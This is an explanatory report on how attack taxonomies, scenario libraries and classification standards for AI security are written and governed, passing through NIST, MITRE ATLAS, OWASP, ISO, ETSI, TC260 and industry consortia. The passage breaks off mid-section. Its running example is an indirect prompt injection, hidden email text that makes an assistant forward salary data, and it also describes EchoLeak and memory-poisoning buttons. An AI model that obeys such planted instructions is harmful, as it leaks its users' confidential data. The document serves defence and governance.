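# Governance of standards and taxonomies for AI attacks and evaluation scenarios

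## What attack taxonomies, scenario libraries and classification standards are

Attack taxonomies, scenario libraries and classification standards are reference documents for securing and testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An attack taxonomy sorts the ways someone can attack an AI system into defined categories. An evaluation scenario describes a situation in which a tester runs a system, including the inputs and scoring rules. A scenario library is a maintained collection of scenarios that several testers can use. A classification standard is an agreed rule for assigning incidents, attacks or test results to categories or severity levels. Government agencies, non-profit organisations, universities and companies write these documents, and most of them are voluntary.

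In practice, these documents depend on one another. Testing whether a product withstands an attack requires a name and definition for the attack, a scenario in which to try it, and a rule for classifying the outcome. If two laboratories define the attack or grade the outcome differently, nobody can compare their results.

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. The assistant can read, summarise and send emails. An outsider emails an employee and includes a line in white type on a white background that tells the assistant to forward recent messages about salaries to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden line along with everything else and forwards the messages.

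Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text that steers a model, and the injection is indirect because the attacker plants the text in material the system will read, without using the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the weakness to LLMs taking in data and instructions through the same channel. One of its examples is an email client that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. Text in white type can still be an injection under *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose definition includes text that humans can't see, as long as the model processes it.

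*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a similar flaw in a real product, Microsoft's office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could extract private data by sending a single crafted email, without the user clicking anything.

To turn the email example into an evaluation scenario, a tester has to settle details that the definition leaves open: a mailbox, a planted message, an ordinary user request, a list of things the assistant may do, and a scoring rule. For the scoring rule, the tester has to decide whether the assistant fails if it drafts the forwarded message and then asks for permission, and whether it passes if it ignores the hidden line but never produces the summary. AgentDojo, one of the public test sets that Vassilev and colleagues list, covers this family of attacks. It measures how easily data returned by an outside tool can hijack an agent, meaning an AI system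 that takes actions through tools.

Developers can train a system on public scenarios, which makes those scenarios unreliable as a test. Testers can respond with held-out scenarios, which they keep from developers. Even then, a good score soon becomes outdated. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

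The final step is to label the flaw. According to the software security company Checkmarx, Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and counts that score as critical. The score rates the flaw's severity and doesn't measure how many people lost data.

### One email under three schemes

The NIST taxonomy, which security staff usually cite as AI 100-2, classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The email assistant is a generative system, one that produces content, and the attack comes after deployment. The attacker's goal is what the taxonomy calls a privacy compromise, and the capability is control over a resource that the model will read. The sender needs to know little more than that the assistant reads mail,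 so this is close to a black-box attack, in which the attacker has almost no information about the system. If a former employee who knew how the company had set up the assistant sent the same message, the attack would count as gray-box.

An attack's category depends largely on the attacker's goal. The same trick would count as an integrity violation if the hidden line had told the assistant to write a false summary, and as an availability breakdown if it had set the assistant an endless task. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list indirect prompt injection under all of these goals.

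*ATLAS* (2020), a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, describes attacks step by step. It separates tactics, the attacker's aims at each step, from techniques, the means used to achieve them. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics. An analyst would record the email case as a chain: the attacker finds out that incoming mail triggers the assistant, plants the instructions (indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001), gets the assistant to search the mailbox, and has it send out what it finds. The entry for the last step, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086), explicitly includes sending emails. Full records are longer. *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of an ATLAS case, lists 14 steps and 12 techniques for a staged attack on a customer-service agent that monitors an inbox.

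MITRE also labels each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Indirect injection is labeled "demonstrated" and exfiltration through an agent's tools "realized", so anyone who cites ATLAS as evidence that the email attack is real should specify which step they mean. Classifying an attack also takes judgement. In November 2025 the editors added a separate entry for triggered injections, which are set off by an event in the victim's environment. An attack on an assistant that acts when mail arrives, rather than when the employee asks, might belong there instead.

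The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications is a ranked list of risks, mainly for people who build and secure software. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top five in the 2026 edition, in order, as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data or model poisoning. The other five are unbounded consumption (use of computing resources without limit), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. The email case involves the top three risks. Planted text changed the model's behaviour, confidential data left through an unauthorised channel, and the assistant could write to strangers without asking anyone. The last of these is excessive agency, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*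 (2026) traces to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

| | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question for the analyst | What did the attacker want, control and know? | What did the attacker do, in what order? | What was weak in the application? |
| The email case | Privacy compromise by indirect prompt injection, close to black-box | A chain from planted instructions to exfiltration through a tool | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency |
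| The same leak with no attacker | Out of scope | Out of scope | Excessive agency may still apply |

The bottom row describes an accident. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the salary figures to Sam in accounts, and the assistant picks a Sam at another company. The same data leak, but no adversary is involved. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures, and ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so neither covers this case. OWASP's excessive agency category does, because it includes damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous output as well as from manipulated output.

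OWASP (2026) publishes mappings from its list to NIST and ATLAS. These help readers find related entries but cannot make counts comparable, because the same email could appear once in a register of attacker goals, three times in a register of weaknesses and a dozen times in a register of techniques.

### What depends on the choice of categories

Companies tend to test for the attacks that a taxonomy lists. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) offer a rival taxonomy from the technology company Cisco, with 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques. They expect a company worried about tampering with its AI system's communications to pick the matching objective and prioritize testing the techniques under it. This makes tests easier to choose, but a technique missing from the taxonomy will probably go untested, at least by companies that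 work from the list.

Categories also determine what counts as an incident. Microsoft found 31 companies that had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so that a click would tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft classified these under two ATLAS attack techniques, though the companies may well regard them as marketing. A register limited to theft and outages would have left them out.

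The reverse problem arises when practitioners fear an attack that seldom appears in incident records. Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injection would drop out of OWASP's top ten if the list were based on incident counts alone. The list's editors say that security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk, and incident counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

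Buyers and regulators can cite a standard definition when they set requirements. "The assistant must be secure" is hard to enforce, while "the supplier shall test for indirect prompt injection as NIST AI 100-2 defines it" gives both sides something to check. NIST AI 100-2 makes no recommendation on how much risk is tolerable, so the contract has to state whether, for example, one leak in a thousand attempts is acceptable. Buyers who rely on a top-ten list also can't cite it for the eleventh risk, however serious that risk may be for them.

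How a company classifies an attack can also affect what it buys. A company that files the email case under prompt injection may look for a product that detects malicious text. If it files the case under excessive agency, the obvious remedy is to stop the assistant from writing to outside addresses, which may need no new product. The difference has a technical basis. Microsoft points out that an injection can bias the text a summariser produces, but can trigger an action when the target is an agent.

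Security vendors are closely involved in this work. OWASP announced an expanded directory of AI security products together with its 2026 list, and printed endorsements from companies that sell such products. Zenity, which secures AI agents, describes working with MITRE on ATLAS techniques for agents, including the exfiltration technique in the email case. Chang and colleagues compare their framework, Cisco's, with ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy, OWASP's lists and other industry guidance on seven aspects of coverage, and only Cisco's gets a "Yes" on all seven. People who sell defences often know the attacks best, so their involvement doesn't prove that a category is bad, and the exfiltration technique describes a real attack. The Cisco comparison deserves less weight because Chang and colleagues gave their own framework full marks.

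### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A law binds people whether or not they agree to it, and courts or public authorities enforce it. A standard comes from a standards body, which writes and maintains it by a published procedure. That procedure usually requires consensus, meaning general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after members have considered objections. A guideline is advice, and its author may follow any procedure or none. A benchmark is a test with a score. AgentDojo, for example, measures how often an assistant obeys a planted instruction, but a buyer needs another document, or a decision, to set the highest acceptable rate.

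NIST AI 100-2, ATLAS and the OWASP list are not standards by this definition, though people often call them standards. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST AI 100-2 is voluntary, establishes no legal requirement and provides no legal defence, but they intend it to inform later standards.

A voluntary document can become binding without any change to its text, most simply through a contract. If a hospital buys the email assistant and the supplier agrees in the contract to test it against every entry in the OWASP list, skipping a test breaches the contract. Public procurement has a wider reach, because when a government department makes the same tests a condition of bidding, every supplier that wants the work has to run them, including those that had no part in writing the list.

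Legislators can also cite a document in a law, making it either compulsory or one accepted way to meet a legal duty. The European Union does the latter with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to add technical detail to an EU law. A company that follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

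The edition matters in all of these cases because the contents change. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, and MITRE added techniques to ATLAS as recently as 31 July 2026. If a contract refers to "the current version", whoever edits the document can change part of the contract's terms. Naming an edition prevents this, but the obligation then stays fixed as attacks change.

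### Hosting, admission and independence

Once people can lose a contract or break a law because of a list of attacks, it matters who hosts the list, who may help write it, and how the body that writes it stays independent.

The host institution is the organisation that owns, edits and publishes a taxonomy or library. It may be a public agency such as NIST or a non-profit such as MITRE. It could also be a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for its own industry, often under a public supervisor.

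Who is admitted to a standards committee determines whose knowledge and interests influence the text. Many standards bodies assign each committee member to an interest category, such as producer, user, academic or public authority. In Europe, much of the access is through mirror committees, which are national committees that set their country's position in European or international ones. The European committee for AI is JTC 21, where the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC jointly write standards for the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

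A body can protect its independence with a balance rule, which limits the share of seats or votes that one interest category may hold. The rule guards against dominance, where one interest has enough influence to keep other views from being considered fairly. Capture is a more lasting condition in which a body that exists to serve the public, or everyone its documents affect, comes to decide regularly in favour of one interest.

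An industry can capture a standards committee without bribing anyone or breaking a rule. If the makers of email assistants held most of the seats, they could define an incident as a leak for which the victim can prove an attacker's intent. Every vote might follow the procedure, but the salary figures that went to the wrong Sam would never be counted in the statistics. A committee full of security vendors might make the opposite mistake and define incidents so broadly that every assistant on the market seems to need another layer of protection.

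## Choosing the institution that keeps the taxonomy

The institution that hosts a taxonomy chooses its editor, who decides whether to accept, for example, a definition of an incident that leaves out an email sent to the wrong person. The host also owns the document's name, sets the dates of new editions and often hears about attacks before the public does. Six kinds of organisation now do this work for AI: government institutes, a non-profit research corporation, a volunteer project, industry consortia, formal standards bodies and, in China, a committee under state direction. They differ most in how quickly they can add a new attack and in who can order them to stop the work.

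### Government institutes

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, revises its taxonomy without a vote. The authors write a draft, the public comments on it, and NIST decides what to change. It published one edition on 4 January 2024 and the next on 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules. Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of a third edition on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and gives these attacks their own index so that other documents can cite a single entry (NIST, 2026).

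NIST is a good candidate to keep the taxonomy. It sells no security products, publishes the taxonomy for free, and draws on outside experts while keeping control of the document. Two of the draft's five authors work at NIST, and the other three work at Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Two of the 2025 edition's six authors came from Cisco, which published a competing taxonomy later that year.

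NIST's weakness as keeper of the taxonomy is that it updates slowly. Nearly 15 months separated the first two editions, and almost 20 more passed before the new draft. When NIST found an error in the 2025 edition in June 2025, it posted a notice and left the correction for a future revision, according to the publication page for that edition (Vassilev et al.). In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof supporting a security model in which AI developers continuously monitor and update their systems (NIST, 2026), but it doesn't maintain its own taxonomy that way.

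A government can also change a host's purpose. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Those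 duties give foreign regulators reason to hesitate before adopting a reference document from the centre.

The centre is also fragile. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry,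 while others expect the connection to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The taxonomy has fared better, probably because its lead author works in a different part of NIST, the Computer Security Division. The new draft came out the day after the Associated Press story. But politics has still affected its vocabulary. A recent executive order directs federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official messages and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The draft therefore covers the security of "SI systems", and NIST has moved it from the AI 100 series to a new series, as SP 2400-102. The draft is meant to establish a common language, but the EU AI Act still regulates "AI systems", so a European lawyer who cites the draft will have to explain that the two terms mean the same thing.

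The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is better known for tests than for taxonomies. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software that any laboratory can use to run the same evaluation scenarios, and a public scenario library has developed around it. The institute also tests some leading models before their release, so it learns of weaknesses much earlier than a volunteer project would. Like its counterpart in Washington, it depends on the government of the day, though the effects so far have been milder. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or free speech.

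Neither institute can yet certify that an AI system is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK institute's warning that evaluations cannot currently give confident assurance of safety. A buyer can use a public institute's scenarios to compare products, but passing them doesn't show that a product is fit to handle salaries.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the problem of a hidden interest

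The best-known case of suspected state influence on a technical standard also involves NIST. In 2006 NIST recommended four methods of generating random numbers, which encryption software needs to make secret keys. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency.

The method relied on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with its own rule of addition. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator kept a secret number s. In each round it output most of the digits of one coordinate of the point sQ and took its next secret number from the point sP.

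Suppose that whoever chose the points first picked a number e and set P = eQ. The output would look random to everyone else, but that person could recover sQ from it by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying by e would then give e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, publicly pointed out this possibility in August 2007, but NIST kept the method. In September 2013 The New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and had also pushed it on an international standards group, until the agency "became the sole editor". NIST advised against the method that same month and published a revised standard without it in June 2015, almost eight years after the warning. An outside committee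 that reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. Nobody has published the number e, so the back door is still strongly suspected but unproven.

An attack taxonomy has no secret constant, and anyone can read its definitions and object to them. Someone trying to influence it would more likely leave something out, such as a technique that an intelligence agency uses and would prefer not to see listed. A rival catalogue could expose such a gap. Held-out scenarios are closer to Dual_EC_DRBG, because outsiders can't inspect them and have to trust the host. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, a platform that grades models on data only NIST holds. CAISSI also wrote voluntary practices for handling AI incidents with the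 NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Because every reader can check those published practices, the NSA's part in them is a much smaller concern than a part in choosing hidden test data would be.

### MITRE and its member companies

MITRE updates its taxonomy much faster than NIST does. The ATLAS site launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques (MITRE, 2021) and had 66 in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) and 101 in May 2026 (MITRE, 2026). MITRE used to release new versions irregularly, with none between March and October 2024, but now releases one every month.

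Much of the growth came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE started in 2024 so that companies could contribute to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit it with helping to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also describe a new type of rapid report for major incidents, and code for staging attacks such as prompt injection against a company's chatbot. That code could become the start of a scenario library. The 16 companies they thank include five banks, several security vendors and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The project therefore gets more input from people who defend AI systems than from those who build the largest models.

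Outsiders may submit techniques and cases to ATLAS, but MITRE decides what goes in. In February, MITRE (2026) announced an advisory council for ATT&CK, its older catalogue, which covers attacks on computer systems in general and supplied 14 of the first 16 tactics in ATLAS. The ATT&CK Advisory Council advises on strategy, content, methodology and funding. MITRE calls the council independent. Two of its 12 members work for MITRE, eight for companies, one for CISA and one for Purdue University, and none represents a consumer or civil-liberties group. The council has no governing authority, so MITRE can reject its advice. Its remit is ATT&CK, and nothing obliges MITRE to seek the same advice on ATLAS.

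This arrangement has advantages for a catalogue of current attacks. A small professional staff can publish a new technique within weeks, and the maturity labels show users how much evidence supports it. No company has a formal veto over entries about its own product.

MITRE's dependence on the US government is the main reason for caution. It operates a federally funded cybersecurity research centre for NIST, and in December 2025 MITRE (2025) announced two AI centres that it will also run for the agency, drawing on ATLAS among other tools. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal contract to run the CVE programme, which assigns identification numbers to software flaws, was about to expire. CISA extended the contract only at the last moment. ATLAS is smaller and its data are in a public repository, so another organisation could carry on from the last release, but it would have to find editors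 and persuade users to move to the new site.

### A volunteer project with insiders' votes

OWASP's list comes from a project that anyone may join. Most of the project's decisions need no vote, though its rules require one for matters such as strategic direction and legal standing. Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, a member posts a proposal and waits at least 72 hours, and the proposal can go ahead if nobody objects. The project calls this lazy consensus. The 72 hours can include a weekend, so a proposal posted on Friday evening can pass on Monday evening.

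Everyone may express an opinion in a vote, but only the board, the core management team and the leaders of approved initiatives have binding votes. The board and core team together elect new board members, the board appoints core team members, and both groups vote on the proposals that make someone an initiative leader. The existing board and core team therefore choose everyone who gets a binding vote. The board can rewrite the governance rules alone, and no rule limits how many votes one company's staff may hold.

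This light procedure lets people who build and secure software revise a short list quickly and with little money, and the 2026 edition shows that they are willing to reorder it. The project publishes its text under a Creative Commons licence, so critics can copy the list, change it and publish their own version on the same terms, which few formal standards bodies allow. The procedure is a poor basis for a legal duty, because a supplier that lost a contract over the list could fairly ask who had represented its interests during those 72 hours. The project is also vulnerable to fatigue, since an initiative may end when its leader leaves and nobody takes over.

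### Industry consortia

A consortium of AI developers has the most direct access to knowledge about new models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only companies that develop the most capable models can be members, and the members control the governing board. In December 2024, the Forum published a preliminary taxonomy of pre-deployment safety evaluations, followed in February 2025 by another for evaluations of biological risk. Both classify tests rather than attacks, so they are useful to someone designing a scenario library.

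Members can draw on experience with unreleased systems and, under an agreement from March 2025, exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats. But the same companies take the tests that the taxonomies describe. If they called a weak type of test adequate, there would be no outside member to disagree. This problem would be just as serious in a standards authority run by developers.

The Coalition for Secure AI has a wider membership. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and others started it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, an established standards consortium. Sponsoring companies govern it, while technical contributors work in public repositories. It has produced guidance on responding to AI incidents and a map, built on material Google donated, that links each AI risk to controls a company can apply. However, choosing the map as the reference for the whole field would give Google's view of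 security an early advantage.

MLCommons is the strongest of the three as a host for tests. This consortium of companies and universities began with speed tests for AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a chatbot safety test that covers 12 hazard categories. The test has about 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 hidden ones for official grading. A system earns the middle grade, "good", if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a reference system. In October 2025 MLCommons added an early version of a test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

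The hidden prompts and the common grading rule are the best argument for MLCommons as a host. However, it grades systems relative to a reference system, so a "good" system may still be bad if the reference system is bad. Companies whose models MLCommons grades can also join the working groups that design the tests. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but someone outside the membership ought to check the hidden prompts and the choice of reference system.

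### Formal standards bodies

Formal bodies are slower because more people can block a decision. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each member country's national standards body has one vote, and its mirror committee decides how to cast it.

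A draft passes the main ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. If 24 countries vote as participating members, with 17 for and seven against, the draft fails because 29 per cent voted against it, even though 71 per cent voted in favour. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years.

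SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. It gave governments and companies common definitions when few of them had planned for generative AI. Another subcommittee, SC 27, handles security, and its standard on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, was still a draft in 2025. The best reason to want an ISO definition is that ISO's rules make it hard for any one government to change, but those rules also make ISO unsuitable for keeping a catalogue of attacks that needs monthly updates.

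ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, admits companies, universities and public bodies directly. Its members try to reach consensus and, if they can't, may hold a weighted vote, in which a proposal needs 71 per cent to pass. A member's weight rises with its contribution class, which for companies depends on turnover, so large suppliers have more votes than small ones. For full European standards, national standards bodies vote instead. ETSI issued a classification of AI threats, TS 104 050, in March 2025 and a set of baseline security requirements, TS 104 223, the following month. The requirements became a European standard, EN 304 223, around the turn of 2026. Members produced a usable text quickly and ETSI publishes it free, which suits small buyers. But weighting votes by turnover is hard to defend when members are deciding what counts as an attack on a large company's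 product.

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has a narrower job, but its work has larger legal consequences. According to CEN-CENELEC, it adopts international texts, including those of SC 42, where they fit, and writes European ones where EU law requires something else. At the European Commission's request, it is drafting harmonised standards for the AI Act, including prEN 18282 on cybersecurity.

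Article 15 of the Act already lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but not prompt injection. JTC 21 can explain where the hidden line in the email belongs, but it can't rewrite the Act, and any category it adds has to fit the Commission's request. This tie to the law gives JTC 21 an authority that MITRE lacks, but it also means that JTC 21 doesn't fully control its timetable or scope.

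### China's state-led committee

China links the taxonomy, the test and the legal requirement more closely than the United States or Europe does. The responsible committee is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It works under China's standards administration and takes direction from the Cyberspace Administration, which also regulates online services. Companies and research institutes help draft its texts, but state bodies approve the national standards.

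In February 2024 TC260 issued security requirements for generative AI services, which listed 31 risks in five groups. TC260 told providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks, and recommended updating it at least once a month. A model passed if reviewers found at least 90 per cent of a sample of its answers acceptable. Providers used such tests in the security assessments that the Cyberspace Administration requires before a public launch. The government turned the requirements into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. TC260 also publishes a broader AI safety governance framework, issued in September 2024 and revised a year later.

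TC260's scheme is efficient to administer. A provider knows which risks to test, how many questions to ask and what score to reach, and the regulator can see the results. Western taxonomies leave nearly all of that to contracts. But the first group of risks in TC260's scheme is content that violates "core socialist values", including threats to the political system. A foreign laboratory that adopted the whole scheme would be grading compliance with censorship alongside security. Chinese critics of the categories also have little chance of removing them, because the state that enforces the scheme directs the committee that writes it. TC260's question bank and update schedule are worth copying, but the state's control of the committee is a reason to keep at least one other institution as a host for the taxonomy.

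### Who sees the incidents

Even with a good procedure, an institution can't catalogue attacks that nobody reports, and developers hold the richest records. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, to find out how well existing security frameworks described what the users had done. No public host could have done that study, because only the company can see the accounts. The data are biased, because they cover only users whom Anthropic caught and concern people using AI to attack others more than people attacking AI.

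MITRE receives cases from users and member companies, and since 2024 it has run an AI incident-sharing scheme that lets contributors stay anonymous. Frontier Model Forum members can share information with each other, which helps their security teams but doesn't add cases to anyone else's catalogue. OWASP relies on public records and practitioners' judgement.

NIST is further behind on sharing incident information. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists such sharing as future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans a standing group in which practitioners can exchange lessons. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents will go to national authorities, not to JTC 21. A standards committee could therefore spend years refining a category while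 the people who know how often it occurs work at another organization.

A new host should agree with developers on access to incident data before it debates its categories. Under a modest agreement, developers might send a short, anonymous description of each new technique within a month and keep the full logs. Without an agreement, the host will depend on whatever companies choose to publish.

### One host or several

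The argument for a single central host starts with the fact that competing schemes confuse companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, describes companies that don't know which frameworks and standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. It also describes how hard it is for a new rule-writer to improve the situation, because a distinct scheme may be better than the old ones but adds to the clutter, while a copy reduces the clutter but entrenches the original's flaws. Having several schemes also lets suppliers choose the one that suits them, so the maker of the email assistant could test against the list with the fewest entries on agents and advertise a perfect score.

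A central host could also pool funding and make evaluation more independent of developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by developers or by firms they select. The proposal concerns evaluation, but a body that accredits evaluators needs common scenarios and labels, so it would soon have to choose or write a taxonomy.

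However, the host institutions have not been stable. Within about 18 months, the US government changed its AI centre's name twice and its mission once, while a contract deadline threatened the CVE programme. If either had been the world's only source of AI security terms, everyone else would have had to wait or improvise. Having several schemes is also practical because incident analysts, developers and legislators need different things from a taxonomy. A single document covering all their needs would be long and would probably serve none of them well.

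However, having several hosts offers less protection than it appears to. Dual_EC_DRBG appeared in both a NIST and an ISO standard, so the second host repeated the suspected flaw instead of catching it. Today's AI hosts also overlap in staff and membership. An employee of the UK institute helped write NIST's taxonomy. Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the Coalition for Secure AI and MITRE's Secure AI project, and sits on the ATT&CK council. When several hosts agree on a category, a reader should therefore ask whether they judged it independently.

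Published mappings are the usual compromise, and they need more upkeep than the people who write them tend to expect. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 101 in May 2026, so a mapping finished in September would have lacked at least 35 techniques, about a third of the list, by May. Connecting every pair among six schemes takes 15 mappings, but only five if one scheme serves as the common vocabulary and the others map to it. Even a single host can end up with two schemes. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records the addition of AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, and MITRE continued to publish ATLAS as well. MITRE's *Version History* shows that ATT&CK changes about every six months rather than every month.

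A usable mapping identifies the edition of each taxonomy and specifies whether two entries match exactly, overlap, or differ in breadth, with one containing the other. It also needs an owner and a date for the next check. In the email case, ATLAS's "exfiltration through an agent's tools" only overlaps with OWASP's "excessive agency", because an assistant can have too much power without an attacker using it. If the mapping treated the two as equal, anyone using it to compile statistics would count accidents as attacks.

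It is better for several institutions to catalogue attacks and for one to set the rules for counting them. Rival catalogues do little harm, and comparing them can reveal gaps, but totals produced under rival counting rules can't be added together. Within a jurisdiction, one body should therefore decide which label each incident gets and keep the official test set, drawing candidates from the catalogues. That body also needs a designated successor with a current copy of the data and permission to continue the work.

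### Matching the host to the purpose

Two of the choices below are close calls. NIST has so far defined attacks more clearly than ISO, but a single executive order changed the main noun in NIST's taxonomy, so a vocabulary meant to last is safer at ISO, where many countries vote. MLCommons has a working system for hidden tests, but it must grade its own members' products, whereas a public institute has no members. NIST already runs such tests, and the UK institute has more money and, at present, steadier management than CAISI.

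| Purpose | Host | Reason | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast threat catalogue | MITRE ATLAS, with OWASP's list for software developers | Monthly releases and a label for the evidence behind each technique | Another organisation agrees to continue from the public data if MITRE's funding fails |
| Stable vocabulary | ISO/IEC, starting from NIST's definitions | No single government can change a term | Users get a dated supplement for new attacks between editions |
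| Legal requirement | CEN-CENELEC for the EU AI Act, TC260 in China, and elsewhere a contract that cites a dated NIST edition | The host, or the contract, has a recognised route to legal effect | The law or contract sets the acceptable failure rate |
| Shared test set | A public institute for held-out scenarios, MLCommons for practice scenarios | Developers can prepare without seeing the test that counts | Inspectors from outside the host and the industry can examine the hidden scenarios |

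## Deciding whether AI developers may run their own standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards authority without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The three are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models, and their authority would be a seventh kind of host. Its standards could settle how a lab tests a model before release, which failures the lab reports and who may audit it. If the email assistant ran on a Google model, Google would help decide whether the leak of salary figures was a reportable incident.

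The companies modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. Much of the argument about the new authority is about the fact that nobody in government could overrule it, whereas a federal agency can overrule FINRA.

### How the plan lost its government supervisor

The plan followed an improvised government intervention in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models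 with no rules to go by.

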